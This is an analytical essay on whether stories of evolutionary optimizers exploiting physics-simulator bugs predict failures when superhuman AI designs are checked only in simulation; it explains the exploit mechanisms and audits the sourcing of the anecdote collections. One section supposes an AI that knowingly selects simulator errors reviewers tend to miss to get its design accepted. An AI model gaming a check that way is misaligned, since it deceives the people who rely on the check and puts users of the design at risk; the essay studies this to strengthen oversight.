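# Whether simulator-exploit anecdotes predict failures of simulation-checked superhuman AI designs

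## What it means to check an AI's design only in simulation

Engineers use computer simulation to estimate how a bridge, an engine part or a robot will behave before anyone builds it. Usually a physical test follows. In a simulation-only check, the people responsible skip that test and accept the design because it passes in simulation. People disagree about whether to rely on such a check for designs from a very capable AI. Much of the dispute concerns anecdotes in which an automated search scored well in a physics simulator by exploiting an error in it.

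Suppose a company allows its AI only to answer questions. An engineer asks it for a lighter bracket to hold a pump and gets a drawing file for a thin, branching part that nobody on the team would have drawn. Nobody can follow the AI's long explanation, so the team loads the file into the company's stress-analysis program and applies the loads that the bracket will meet. The program calculates a peak stress well below what the alloy can bear. A colleague reruns the calculation on another computer and gets the same number.

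The rerun rules out a slip such as a wrong file or a mistyped load, but it doesn't show whether the program models this bracket correctly. If the program handles thin junctions badly, it will make the same error on both machines, and because the reviewers don't understand the shape, they can't catch the error themselves.

Writers on AI safety call an AI of this kind an oracle. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, define an Oracle AI as one that acts in the world only by answering questions, and they find that even this restricted AI still poses considerable control problems. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, gives one reason the restriction limits the AI's influence less than it seems to. An oracle still affects the world through what its clients do with its answers, as when the client bolts the bracket to a pump.

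Drexler is nonetheless optimistic about AI design services. The core of the service he describes is a loop that formulates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against objectives and constraints. Designs that survive screening may go into use, and experience from use informs later designs. He notes that human engineers organize their work in much the same way. His case for safety is mostly about goals. Each component has a bounded task, and the adviser optimizes its advice for what would happen if the client took it, so it has no motive to shade its estimates to get the client to say yes. Drexler grants that the AI's competence still limits the quality of its assessments. An honest AI with a modest goal can therefore still recommend a bracket that breaks, because its simulator was wrong.

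Simple versions of this arrangement already exist. *Physics-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a system in which language models write the code for load-bearing parts. A finite-element program then divides each part into small pieces, computes the stress in each piece, and returns a safety factor, which is roughly the load the part can bear divided by the load it will face. The target is a factor between 2 and 5, and the approved parts tended to have factors near the top of that range.

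### The terms

An *optimizer* is any procedure that searches for designs or behaviors with a high score. Examples are an evolutionary algorithm, which varies designs at random and keeps the better ones, and a language model that proposes a part, receives the result and proposes another. A *simulator* is a program that computes how a design would behave, used in place of a physical test. *Simulator error* is *e*(*x*) = *s*(*x*) − *r*(*x*), where *s*(*x*) is the simulated score of design *x* and *r*(*x*) is the score it would earn if built. An optimizer that works only in simulation receives *s*(*x*) = *r*(*x*) + *e*(*x*), so it cannot distinguish a good design from one whose score the error inflates using the score alone.

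Some of this error comes from the physical theory in the program, such as a wrong value for friction. The rest, called *numerical artifact*, comes from the computation, such as a time step that is too long, a mesh that is too coarse, or a number format that rounds.

A *simulator exploit* is a design or behavior whose high score depends on simulator error. The exploit need not be intentional. The term is narrower than *specification gaming*, which is behavior that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, *Specification gaming*, 2020). For example, a team that asks for a light bracket but forgets to mention vibration has a specification problem even if its simulator is perfect.

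The *reality gap* is the loss of performance when something optimized in simulation is used in the real world. For robots, *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces this gap to wrong dynamics, misrepresented sensor readings, training that does not cover the conditions the robot meets, and success tests that pass failures, such as an insertion that reaches the right depth but would not hold in a real fixture. A bracket has no sensors, but the other three sources have obvious counterparts in bracket design.

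For a check that only accepts or rejects, a single probability is handier. Nehme, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *RoboBuilder*, had AI agents design small robots from standard parts to cross obstacles, and then built the robots that passed in simulation. They define the gap as

Pr[the design fails when built | it passes in simulation].

The first simulator used public data about the parts. Fifteen designs passed in it, but none crossed the real course. Tyres gripped the boards less than the simulator assumed, and one kind of pin held 4.5 newton-millimetres, not the assumed 24.5. An agent can benefit from the simulator's error about the pin without having looked for it.

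### The argument

Put as a chain, the argument against simulation-only checks of a superhuman AI's designs goes like this:

1. Every simulator has errors.
2. Optimizers have found and used errors that the simulator's designers did not know of.
3. Stronger optimizers find subtler errors.
4. Subtle errors escape the people who review the designs.
5. So simulation-only checks become less reliable as the capability of the optimizer grows.

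Hardly anyone disputes that simulators have errors. The evidence that optimizers have exploited them comes from case reports, and sceptics reply that those involved crude simulators and naive optimizers. The argument becomes specific to AI with the claim that stronger optimizers are more likely to exploit such errors. The usual source for this claim is Krakovna and her co-authors, then at DeepMind, who count the choice of training environment as part of specifying a task. If the specification is even slightly wrong, they write, a very good algorithm might find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm would miss it and stay closer to what the designer wanted. Correct specification can therefore matter more as algorithms improve. They also consider the objection that simulator bugs are irrelevant to the real world, which has none. They answer that the underlying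 problem is "a failure of abstraction", in which the designer assumed something false, probably without noticing, and the agent exploited the assumption. They hedge these claims throughout, with words such as "might", "can" and "likely".

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) says that a powerful optimizer will "inevitably" discover and exploit the tiniest inaccuracies in a simulator learned from recorded data. The paper is about reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error for reward, inside such simulators. It makes this claim to motivate its method and cites earlier work for it, so the claim is better read as a statement of the worry than as independent evidence for it. Its reason for distrusting average accuracy is more useful here. A simulator can be 99% accurate on average and fail on one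 crucial step, and an optimizer can learn to visit that step again and again. The error that matters is the error at the designs the optimizer ends up choosing, and good agreement on ordinary designs does not bound it.

Two steps in the argument are weaker than they look. The first relies on the word "subtle". If it means that the error is small, reviewers may well miss it, but a small error often does little harm. For example, a program that overstates a bracket's strength by 3% doesn't endanger a part with a twofold safety margin. The dangerous exploits are hard to see and have large effects. Such exploits are possible, for instance when an optimizer returns many times to a step that yields a small gain and the gains add up, but the claim that stronger optimizers find more of them needs evidence.

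The argument's other weak point is its conclusion. Reliability is the share of passing designs that really work, and a stronger optimizer also finds more of those. In an invented example, a weak optimizer produces 100 passing designs, 30 of them exploits, most of them glaring. A strong one produces 100 passing designs with only 10 exploits, all hard to spot. If the simulator is the only check, the failure rate drops from 30% to 10%. If reviewers then throw out 25 of the glaring exploits and none of the subtle ones, 5 of the weak optimizer's remaining 75 designs fail, or about 7%, while the strong optimizer's designs still fail 10% of the time. So whether the check gets worse depends on how common exploits are as well as how hard they are to spot, and the premises above don't cover how common they are.

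### What makes an optimizer stronger

An optimizer can be "stronger" in three separate ways: it can try more designs, search a wider space of designs, or use more knowledge of physics and the simulator. *RoboBuilder* shows all three at once, though it measures success in simulation rather than exploits.

There are roughly 10<sup>68</sup> possible assemblies of only 25 pieces. With 30 simulations per task, random search and a genetic algorithm (a kind of evolutionary algorithm) passed no tasks. With ten times as many simulations, they passed at most 20% of the easiest tasks. Four language-model agents passed 98% of the easiest tasks with at most 60 simulations each, and were allowed to add a custom 3D-printed part in the second 30. The strongest agent passed with its first idea in more than half of its runs. Nehme and colleagues credit the agents' built-in engineering knowledge, and report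 that more exploration did not predict better designs.

More tries raise the chance that some design lands on a large simulator error, even if the optimizer doesn't know where the errors are. A wider design space lets the search leave the region where anyone has compared the simulator with measurements. *Physical AI* warns that a simulator fitted to one robot policy's behavior can remain wrong in regions that policy never visits, and the same is presumably true of a stress program validated on conventional brackets. The optimizer's knowledge could make exploits more or less likely. An optimizer that understands steel may discard a design whose simulated strength is implausibly high, but one that understands the program's contact routine could target its weak spot directly. A superhuman AI would differ from an evolutionary algorithm most of all in knowledge and might need very few tries, so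 it isn't obvious that anecdotes about millions of blind tries apply to it.

### Whether the search used the checking simulator

The engineers with the bracket should also find out whether the AI ran their stress program while it was designing. If it did, the AI has already selected the design for its high score on that program, including any part of that score that comes from the program's error, so passing the same program again adds no evidence. *Physical AI* states the general rule that robot trials "used to select a policy cannot certify it".

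Passing a simulator's test counts for more if the AI never used that simulator, because nothing in the search favored designs that benefit from its errors. An *independent simulator* is a second simulator, not used in the search, on which someone runs the chosen design afterwards. *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (Starostina, Hermann and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check, in which a stent reshaped by a language model was run in a fuller simulation that the language model never had access to.

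Two programs may be only partly independent because they share the same equations or the same wrong table of material properties. The second program also becomes less independent as the team uses it to choose designs. If the team asks for fifty brackets, runs them all on the second program and keeps the best, that program has become part of the search, whether or not the AI saw its results. *Physical AI* makes the equivalent point about held-out evaluation sets, which repeated accept-or-reject decisions gradually make less independent.

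### Stumbling on an error and using it knowingly

An evolutionary algorithm can exploit a simulator's errors with no description of them, because it keeps the variants that score higher, including any that benefit from an error. A language model might do the same by keeping whatever changes raise the score. But it might also work out that the simulator ignores, say, the peeling of a glued joint, and put its joints where that omission raises the score.

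The bracket breaks in either case, but the reviewers' options differ. They cannot question an evolutionary algorithm, whereas a model that has identified an error could report it, and its written reasoning might show the error even if its answer does not. A model that had identified the error and was also trying to get its design accepted could choose errors that reviewers tend to miss. That would take a motive as well as the ability. Drexler worries about this case when he says that an oracle optimized to produce results can be expected to distort its assessments. Evidence that optimizers stumble on errors is not evidence that a model would choose errors to get past reviewers.

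### Three predictions

People who cite simulator exploits as a warning about superhuman AI tend to conflate three predictions that can be accepted or doubted separately: that exploits will occur, that they will become subtler as optimizers improve, and that they will go unnoticed.

One well-documented case is enough to show that exploits can occur. Estimating how often they occur also requires counting the runs in which nothing odd happened, which a collection of striking cases leaves out. To test the prediction about subtlety, experimenters need to compare optimizers of different strength on the same simulator, vary only one kind of strength at a time, and fix their measure of subtlety before looking at the results. A chronological list of exploits would not test it, because simulators, tasks and optimizers have all changed over the years.

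Case reports give the weakest support to the claim that exploits will go unnoticed, because someone noticed every exploit they describe. They may still provide some evidence by showing that an exploit was found late or by luck, but they don't show what share of exploits is missed, which could be tiny or very large. Measuring that share requires either giving reviewers an unlabeled mixture of sound designs and exploits, or building the designs that passed and counting the failures.

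## Case reports of optimizers exploiting simulator errors

Most of the well-known cases come from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms to generate designs. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 firsthand stories from these researchers, only some of which concern simulators. In those, the errors lay in how the program advances time, handles collisions, or stores numbers, or in what physics it leaves out. The type of error determines which designs score too well and what sort of check would catch them.

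### Time integration

In the early 1990s Karl Sims, who worked in computer graphics, evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks. His algorithm varied both the body and the small network that drove the joints, and bred from the highest scorers, such as the fastest swimmers. A typical run had 300 creatures per generation and lasted 50 to 100 generations. Lehman and colleagues report that some of the swimmers twitched small body parts very quickly and moved through the water at unrealistic speeds.

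The cause was how the simulator advanced time. It moved in small steps, computing the forces and updating every position and velocity at each one. Sims first used a simple Euler method. In its explicit form, this method treats velocity and acceleration as constant during each step, which is slightly wrong for anything that swings back and forth.

The size of the error is easy to work out for a weight on a frictionless spring. Let *x* be its position, *v* its velocity and *w* its frequency in radians per second, so that its acceleration is −*w*²*x*. One explicit Euler step of length *h* gives

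new *x* = *x* + *hv*

new *v* = *v* − *hw*²*x*

The energy per unit of mass is ½(*v*² + *w*²*x*²). When the new values go into this formula the cross terms cancel, which leaves

new energy = (1 + *w*²*h*²) × old energy.

A real frictionless spring would keep its energy constant. The simulated one gains a little at every step, and the gains compound.

Suppose the step *h* is 0.01 seconds and a trial lasts ten simulated seconds, or 1,000 steps. (These numbers are illustrative, not Sims's.) A slow paddling motion with *w* = 1 takes about six seconds per stroke and has *wh* = 0.01. Its energy grows by about 10% over the whole trial, which nobody would notice on a screen. A part that swings ten times as fast has *wh* = 0.1. Its energy grows by 1% per step, and it ends the trial with about 20,000 times the energy it started with.

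Water resistance makes the problem even harder to notice. If drag removes energy at a rate *d* per second, the factor per step becomes, on average over a swing, 1 − *dh* + *w*²*h*², so the energy rises only when *w*²*h* exceeds *d*. With *d* = 0.5 and the same time step, that happens at frequencies above about 7. The slow paddle ends the trial with 0.74% of its initial energy, where the exact answer is 0.67%, while the fast one ends with roughly 150 times its initial energy. A programmer who tested a few ordinary motions would therefore see them die away much as they should and have no reason to suspect the program.

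A shorter time step has limited benefit because the same trial then needs more steps. With a step one-tenth as long, the fast frictionless part still ends with 2.7 times its initial energy.

The algorithm could reach this exploit gradually. A mutation that made a limb twitch slightly faster added slightly more energy, so the creature swam slightly faster and left more offspring.

Sims inspected the most successful creatures of each run, and motion like this is hard to miss. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* cites a video of outtakes, "Virtual Creature Bloopers", that shows unexpected methods of cheating. Sims's finished simulator used a more accurate rule that estimates its own error and adjusts the step to suit. After he patched the exploits, the algorithm produced many other ways of moving that broke no physical law, including swimmers that paddled with flippers and others that wound through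 the water like snakes.

### Collisions

Sims also bred creatures for jumping. Some knocked the corners of two of their body parts together in a particular way, which triggered an error in the code for detecting and resolving collisions. The error threw them into the air "like impossibly-strong grasshoppers", as Lehman and colleagues put it. Unlike the twitching, this exploit worked in a single contact, and Sims patched it too.

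Collision code is a likely source of such errors because the simulator moves bodies in discrete time steps. Two solids may already overlap by the time the simulator detects contact, and it then has to push them apart. If it applies too much force, the bodies leave the collision with more energy than they had before it.

In a later case, described in *Unshackling Evolution*, Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013) evolved soft robots made of small cubic cells, some of which swelled and shrank rhythmically like muscle. By default, the robots had to fit in a grid of 10 × 10 × 10 cells. A robot's basic score was the distance its center of mass travelled in ten cycles of swelling and shrinking. Each run bred 30 robots per generation for 1,000 generations.

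To save computing time, the simulator set its time step by a rule of thumb. It gave robots with many cells a short step, on the assumption that they were less stable, and robots with few cells a long one. Lehman and colleagues report that the algorithm reduced the robots to a few cells, so the simulator ran them with a long step. In one such step, the lowest cells could pass into the floor before the simulator detected any contact. The simulator then applied an upward force to push them out, which gave the robot energy that its muscles had not supplied. This happened each time the robot came down, so the robots vibrated and drifted swiftly across the ground.

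A rough calculation shows why the long time step mattered so much. Suppose the corrective force acts like a spring of stiffness *k*. A cell arriving at speed *v* can sink as far as *vh* in one time step of length *h* before the program applies the force. The spring then gives the cell up to ½*k*(*vh*)² of energy that it did not lose while sinking. Doubling the time step quadruples that amount.

In this case the simulator's accuracy depended on the design being simulated. Careful checks on robots of several hundred cells would have tested the simulator at a short time step and revealed little about its accuracy for robots of four or five cells. The width of the design space also mattered, because an optimizer that could only tune the gait of a fixed body could not have removed cells.

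Cheney's team increased the damping on ground contact, raised the minimum robot size and changed how they calculated the time step. The gaits they published include robots that creep like inchworms, push themselves along with a large hind leg, or gallop somewhat like a dog.

### Number overflow

Robert Feldt, a computer scientist, wanted programs to control a system that stops aircraft on a runway. The aircraft catches a cable whose ends run to two drums of tape, and the program sets the brake pressure on the drums for each ten meters of cable. According to *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998), the system must stop aircraft of 4 to 25 tonnes, arriving at 30 to 100 meters per second, within 335 meters. The force in the cable may not exceed 360 kilonewtons, the pilot may not feel more than 2.8 *g*, and the hook has its own limit, which depends on the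 aircraft.

Feldt expected the evolutionary algorithm to need many generations. According to Lehman and colleagues, it produced nearly perfect controllers almost immediately, and they braked even heavy bombers with hardly any strain. These results were suspicious, but no bug turned up in the evolutionary algorithm. The error was in how the simulator calculated the force when the hook catches the cable. A force too large for the computer's number format rolled over to zero, as a car's mileage counter does after its last digit. A controller that produced an enormous force could therefore be recorded as producing none, and get a perfect score for limiting the strain on the hook, cable and pilot.

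Harder braking earned a worse score until the value exceeded the limit of the number format, where the overflow could produce the best possible score. The first generation consists of random programs, and some of those may brake hard enough to exceed the limit immediately. That would explain why the exploit appeared so early, even though a gradual search might have trouble getting past the poor scores just below the limit.

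A hand calculation can expose this kind of result. The most energetic aircraft in the requirements has 88.1 million joules of kinetic energy. To stop it within 335 meters, the system must apply an average force of about 263 kilonewtons, ignoring air resistance, so a simulator that reports a safe stop with almost no force must be wrong. A reviewer can do this division without understanding the evolved program, so a similar check might help with the bracket whose design nobody can understand.

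The published results look quite different from the early ones, and more like what one would expect of a hard problem. Feldt evolved 80 controllers, each the best from a run of 1,000 programs over 200 generations, and tested each on 10,000 combinations of mass and speed. The controllers met the requirements in 87% of the tests on average, ranging from 64% for the worst to 96% for the best.

Feldt also wrote that the evaluation environment had to be free of errors, because it judged every program and was therefore "a single point of failure". He wanted to evolve varied programs so that three of them could outvote one another's mistakes, but if the same faulty simulator selected all three, they could share a mistake that voting can't remove. Even without the overflow, his simulator was a simple mechanical model that ignored the inertia of the hydraulics and the oscillation that a stretching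 tape would cause. Its time step was 62.5 milliseconds, in which the fastest aircraft travels more than six meters.

In a follow-up, *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, Feldt (1999) examined 400 evolved controllers to see which requirements were hard to meet and which were perhaps too easy. None of the 400 exceeded the force limit on the cable, and he suggested that a weaker and possibly cheaper cable might do. Given the earlier overflow, the force calculation should be checked again before anyone orders that cable, since a program that outputs zero for large forces would also show no violations. The average of 263 kilonewtons is well below the limit of 360, so his reading is at least plausible.

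### A missing constraint

William Punch, who worked on evolutionary algorithms, joined a group of physicists in searching for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the hollow cages called buckyballs. The physicists supplied a model of the forces between carbon atoms that Lehman and colleagues call well-vetted. The algorithm found an arrangement to which the model assigned a very low energy, with all the atoms at the same point in space.

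Real atoms repel one another strongly at short range. In a model without enough repulsion, a heap of atoms can score very well because every atom is close to every other. A buckyball has 60 atoms and 90 bonds, while 60 atoms at one point form 1,770 pairs. If a faulty model gave each of those pairs the same energy as one good bond, the heap would score nearly twenty times as well as the buckyball. The model that Punch's collaborators used may have failed in some other way, but this arithmetic suggests how much an optimizer can gain from a missing constraint.

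When the physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, Punch's team asked why the model hadn't detected the violation. The physicists then patched the model to forbid superposition. The next search again returned very low energies, this time from arrangements that broke another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

By the definitions used here, this error is in the program's physical theory and is not a numerical artifact. A finer time step or a larger number format would not have changed the heap's energy. The vetting of the model is weak evidence of its accuracy here, since people who test a model of carbon presumably try arrangements that carbon might adopt. Dann, Mansour and Mohri's warning about average accuracy applies because the algorithm went straight to a region where ordinary tests gave no information.

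It isn't clear why patching worked for Sims and failed for the physicists. Perhaps the carbon model had many more exploitable errors, or perhaps good new structures were so rare that an exploit of any remaining error would beat them. The physicists tried only one patch, so two or three more might have been enough.

### Game engines and a flying robot

*NERO* is a video game in which players train simulated robots, and an evolutionary algorithm adjusts the robots' neural networks while the game runs. Players can put up walls to teach the robots to go around them. During development, the robots kept evolving a wiggle that carried them up and over the walls. The developers traced it to a little-known bug in Torque, the commercial engine that handled the game's physics. Lehman and colleagues write that the robots walked around the walls after the developers fixed the bug.

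The NERO team hadn't written the faulty code. Any group that buys its stress-analysis program from a vendor could also end up relying on someone else's faulty code, although a vendor of engineering software has stronger reasons to test its physics than a game-engine vendor does.

University of Tsukuba's *EC surprising us again* (2026), a note by a supervisor in evolutionary computation, describes a student who wanted to make evolved soft robots more reliable. As a warm-up, the supervisor asked the student to run an ordinary genetic algorithm on a simple task. The student sent back a graph of the best score in each generation, which rose and then levelled off, as it should in a healthy run. The supervisor knew that the problem was tricky and asked for a video of the best robot. In the video, the robot exploited a bug in the physics simulation and flew away.

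Feldt could take the score itself as a warning, because it was too good and came too soon. The Tsukuba graph contained no such warning, and someone who looked only at the numbers would have accepted the result. The supervisor remarks that such cases are usually easy to find with virtual robots, because one can watch them, but that they could also occur in more complex and opaque problems. Calculating the stress in a bracket is one such problem, since a picture of a bracket with wrongly computed stress may look just like a picture of a sound one.

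### Strange results that were not simulator exploits

Collections of these stories mix simulator exploits with other surprises, and some of the best-known examples are cases of specification gaming rather than simulator error. When Sims first rewarded average speed over the ground, he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some adding a somersault. Tall things fall over in reality too, so the fault was in the score, not the simulator. He fixed it by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed. Another team evolved a lens system that performed twice as well as earlier designs, but one of its lenses was more than 20 meters thick. The formal specification allowed this because it set no limit on thickness.

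Other results looked like exploits but were valid. One team evolving gaits for a simulated six-legged robot asked for a gait in which no foot touched the ground, which they thought was impossible. The algorithm returned a high-scoring gait in which the robot lay on its back and walked on its elbows. In another project, a simulated robot arm took five times as long as usual to evolve a way to do its task. The experimenters had accidentally disabled its main motor, and the arm was reaching its targets by slowly swinging its elbow away and whipping it back, so that inertia turned the whole robot.

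These cases complicate Lehman and colleagues' advice that everyone who trains in simulation should look at the result. A reviewer who looks will notice a robot that flies. But a reviewer who rejects whatever looks absurd would also reject the elbow walk, and unconventional designs are often the reason for using an optimizer. To tell a valid design from an exploit, the reviewer has to work out where the energy or force comes from. The whipping arm gets its motion from a working motor and its own inertia, whereas the vibrating soft robot gets it from the floor.

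### A circuit that passed a physical test

Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to set the connections inside a reconfigurable chip so that it could tell a high-frequency square wave from a lower-frequency one. He tested the candidate circuits on the chip itself from the start, so there was no simulator to exploit. After 5,000 generations, he had a circuit that distinguished the signals perfectly.

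Thompson's evolved circuit worked only at the temperatures found in his laboratory, and it depended on manufacturing quirks of that chip. Lehman and colleagues also report that when Thompson switched off the elements that had no connection to the main circuit, expecting no change, the performance got worse. The circuit apparently relied on subtle electromagnetic coupling between parts that were not wired together.

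In the notation of the previous section, Thompson's search received *r*(*x*) with no simulator error, but only for one chip in one room. Performance elsewhere was not part of the score, so the algorithm did not select for it. A company that builds one bracket and loads it once at room temperature runs a similar risk, especially if it used that test to choose among many brackets.

Simulator errors can make people discard good designs as well as accept bad ones. A circuit simulator that left out this coupling would probably have given Thompson's circuit a low score, although the real circuit worked on his bench. Case reports contain few examples of this because people rarely build designs that a simulator has rejected.

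Evolution on hardware sometimes produces sturdier designs than Thompson's circuit. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved simple two-wheeled robots that drove toward a light. Many of them spun their way there, whereas the textbook design steers smoothly. Spinning kept working at high motor speeds where the textbook design failed, and it coped better with differences between individual robots, though it looked inefficient. This is probably because many control settings produce a usable spin but only a narrow range produces smooth steering, so small hardware differences matter less to a robot that spins. Thompson might also have got a sturdier circuit if he had scored each candidate on several chips at several temperatures, though the search would have been slower.

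### What the cases can establish

Sims, Cheney's team and the NERO developers each ran a small experiment by changing the suspect part of the simulator, after which the search found ordinary movement. That is better evidence that the error caused the high score than an after-the-fact explanation. The cases therefore show that simulator exploits are possible and identify several mechanisms behind them.

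The designs that exploited simulator errors tended to lie at an extreme, with very fast limbs, very few cells, very large forces or atoms very close together. It would therefore be sensible to check whether any optimized design lies outside the range in which people have compared the simulator with measurements. However, this pattern comes from only a handful of cases, and exploits at the extremes are also the easiest to notice.

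These reports can't be used to estimate how often optimizers exploit simulator errors. They omit how many of Cheney's runs produced vibrating robots and how many evolved swimmers never twitched, and the collection's editors chose stories from 90 submissions for being surprising. Feldt's near-perfect controllers appeared so quickly that the overflow was probably hard for his algorithm to avoid, but this is evidence about only one bug in one simulator.

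The cases also show no trend with capability. At the sizes given above, a run of Sims's or Cheney's algorithm covered up to about 30,000 designs, and a run of Feldt's up to 200,000. But Feldt's exploit appeared almost immediately, so the larger number of tries can't explain it, and the three simulators had little in common anyway. All the optimizers were evolutionary algorithms that had no information about physics or the programs that scored them, so the cases don't show how an optimizer with that information would compare.

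## How well the case collections are documented

Most of the cases above became well known through two collections, and people who use them in arguments about AI tend to cite a collection instead of the original research. So it matters how the compilers gathered the stories and how much of them an outsider could still check.

### How Lehman and colleagues gathered their stories

Researchers in digital evolution used to share these stories in conversation, or as comic relief in talks. Lehman and colleagues thought stories passed on this way could be distorted or lost, so they asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a coauthor, so the paper has 53 authors. The preprint appeared in 2018, and the version published in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020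 gives the same account of how the collection was made.

The abstract calls the collection "fact-checked". The paper explains how stories were solicited and selected and how authorship was decided, but it describes no procedure for checking a story, such as rerunning an old program, looking through lab notes or asking a second witness. The editors argue that experimenters are well placed to report their own surprise. That is probably right, but Feldt could accurately report that he was surprised and still misremember, some twenty years later, which calculation overflowed.

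Making the contributors coauthors probably made some of the stories more accurate. The four people who wrote the 2013 soft-robot paper were all coauthors of the collection, so each could have objected to the story of the vibrating robots. Punch was a coauthor for the carbon story, but it isn't clear that any of the physicists were. Offering coauthorship also gave people a small reason to tell a story well, since a better story was more likely to earn them a publication.

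A few of the anecdotes include a real check. Babak Hodjat's evolutionary system solved a signal-routing problem with fewer rules than the problem seemed to need. His team suspected a scoring bug, but the solution passed when they tested it on every possible input. It relied on the order in which the logic engine evaluated the rules. The patches to the simulators are also partial checks, but outsiders can confirm only that the creatures in the published work move sensibly, not what they did before the patch.

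Only four of the collection's 32 anecdotes depend on errors in simulated physics, fewer than its reputation suggests. Those four cover five projects: Sims's creatures, Cheney's soft robots, Feldt's aircraft brakes, the NERO robots and Punch's carbon atoms.

### Krakovna's list

The other collection is a public spreadsheet. Krakovna announced it in *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018) as a master list that merged several other people's lists, with a form for anyone to submit more examples. It started with 30 entries, and Krakovna and colleagues reported around 60 in April 2020. An undated later copy, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries, and the newest cites a 2021 paper.

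Krakovna put the entries into a common format, tidied the summaries and left out cases that were merely surprising. She estimated that she had spent about ten hours on the list by the time it had 50 entries. That is too little time to investigate 50 stories, and she never claimed to have done so.

The spreadsheet has one column for the original source and another for whoever passed the example on, which helps readers trace how a story spread. The columns also show how much the two collections overlap. Fourteen of the 62 entries came from Lehman and colleagues' paper, and three more came by another route but also appear there. Roughly eleven entries concern errors in simulated physics, and six of those came from the same paper. Someone who cites both collections for the simulator cases is therefore citing many of the same cases twice.

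The original sources vary widely. One entry is about a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, whose owner rewarded it for speed and penalized it for hitting its bumpers. It learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers at the back. The source is a tweet from an account called Custard Smingleigh, which reached the list through a Tumblr blog. The story may well be true, but there is nothing to check it against. The source for another entry, about an image classifier that inferred the right labels from where files were stored on a hard drive, is a comment on the forum Hacker News.

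An informal source can still be a strong one. One entry describes a robot arm that was supposed to slide a block across a table but moved the table instead. It cites a bug report on the code-sharing site GitHub that names a public training environment, so anyone with the right version of the software could try to reproduce the behavior. This makes the case easier to check than several cases backed by journal articles.

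Some entries may not describe errors. In one, an agent playing *Montezuma's Revenge* learned to make a key reappear, supposedly through a flaw in the emulator, but the entry includes a note that this may be an intentional feature of the game.

The two collections also disagree about a player that researchers evolved for the arcade game *Q\*bert*. The player repeatedly lures an enemy into following it off the edge of the platform. According to Lehman and colleagues, this works because the game fails to count the player's own fall as a lost life, which would be a bug. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, the kill earns enough points for an extra life, which could be how the game normally keeps score. Both accounts trace back to the same 2018 research. A video of the behavior exists, so a patient reader could check which account is right, but most of the older simulator cases have no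 such video on record.

### Where the simulator cases come from

Sims's creatures have the best evidence from the time. His 1994 paper warns, in a passage later writers often repeat, that any bug that leaks energy, and even round-off error, "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures" (quoted in Katherine Hayles, *The Power of Simulation*, 1999). Sims added that letting the creatures find bugs was a lazy and often amusing way to debug a physics program, so he had presumably watched it happen.

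*Specification Gaming Examples* cites Sims's 1994 paper as the original source for all three tricks that the collections attribute to him: swimmers that twitched, jumpers that knocked their own corners together, and creatures that fell over. The paper mentions only the creatures that fell over, as something that the scoring has to prevent. A reader who follows the citation for the twitching will find a general warning and a description of the improved simulator, which no longer had the fault.

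The story of creatures that hit themselves exists in at least three versions. In Hayles's version, a bug in the conservation of momentum let creatures move by striking themselves with paddle-like appendages. Lehman and colleagues describe an error in the collision code that threw creatures into the air when two corners touched in a certain way. In the spreadsheet, creatures gain free energy by "clapping" their body parts together. These could be two different exploits, or one that changed as people retold it. In all three, creatures gain motion from contact between their own parts, which is the point that matters here, but the accounts differ too much to identify the faulty code.

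*Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies* (2001) provides some independent evidence of the general problem. It reports a re-implementation of Sims's creatures on ordinary PCs with off-the-shelf physics engines, and one of its stated aims is to point out the engines' deficiencies and the pitfalls of using them. It can't confirm what Sims saw in his own program, but it shows that he wasn't the only one to have this kind of trouble.

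For Feldt, Cheney and NERO, the spreadsheet lists the project's own paper as the original source but credits Lehman and colleagues for the story. Feldt's 1998 remark that a faulty evaluation environment is a single point of failure is consistent with the overflow story, but a careful engineer could have written it without having encountered an overflow.

The carbon story is the least documented, and its only source is Punch's recollection. Lehman and colleagues give no reference for it, and the spreadsheet cites only their paper. They don't name the physicists or the energy model, or say when it happened. Without the energy model, nobody can find out why it allowed the atoms to pile up, so the missing short-range repulsion suggested earlier remains a guess. The anecdote printed next to the carbon story is better documented. Marc Schoenauer's evolutionary algorithm inferred underground rock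 layers from echoes, and its best-scoring layouts were absurd piles of polyhedral rocks. Schoenauer and his coauthors published that result in 1999, including an expert's verdict that nobody with any experience of seismic data could accept such a solution.

More recent cases have better records, mostly because people now publish their failures along with clips of them. The spreadsheet includes a 2015 video by Jesús Higueras, in which a creature that should cling to a ceiling snaps out of bounds through a bug in the physics engine, and a 2019 video by the YouTuber Code Bullet, in which a walking figure clips one leg into the other and slides along. OpenAI's 2019 report describes how agents playing hide-and-seek learned to ride on boxes and launch themselves off ramps. The case of a simulated running robot whose pursuit of speed ended in an overflow error comes from a 2021 paper by Zhang and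 colleagues and also has a clip.

| Case | The project's own publication | Where the account of the exploit comes from | Video or images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sims: twitching swimmers | 1994 paper, general warning only | Lehman and colleagues, with Sims as coauthor | Outtakes exist, but Sims's page doesn't say which exploits they show |
| Sims: creatures that hit themselves | 1994 paper, general warning only | Hayles and Lehman and colleagues, in different versions | Same outtakes |
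| Feldt: force overflow | 1998 paper | Lehman and colleagues, with Feldt as coauthor | None in either collection |
| Cheney: robots that sink into the floor | 2013 paper | Lehman and colleagues, with the whole 2013 team as coauthors | Still frames |
| NERO: walking up walls | 2005 paper | Lehman and colleagues, with two of the game's developers as coauthors | None in either collection |
| Punch: carbon atoms at one point | None cited | Lehman and colleagues, with Punch as coauthor | None in either collection |
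| Higueras: creature leaves through the ceiling | None cited | His 2015 video | The video itself |
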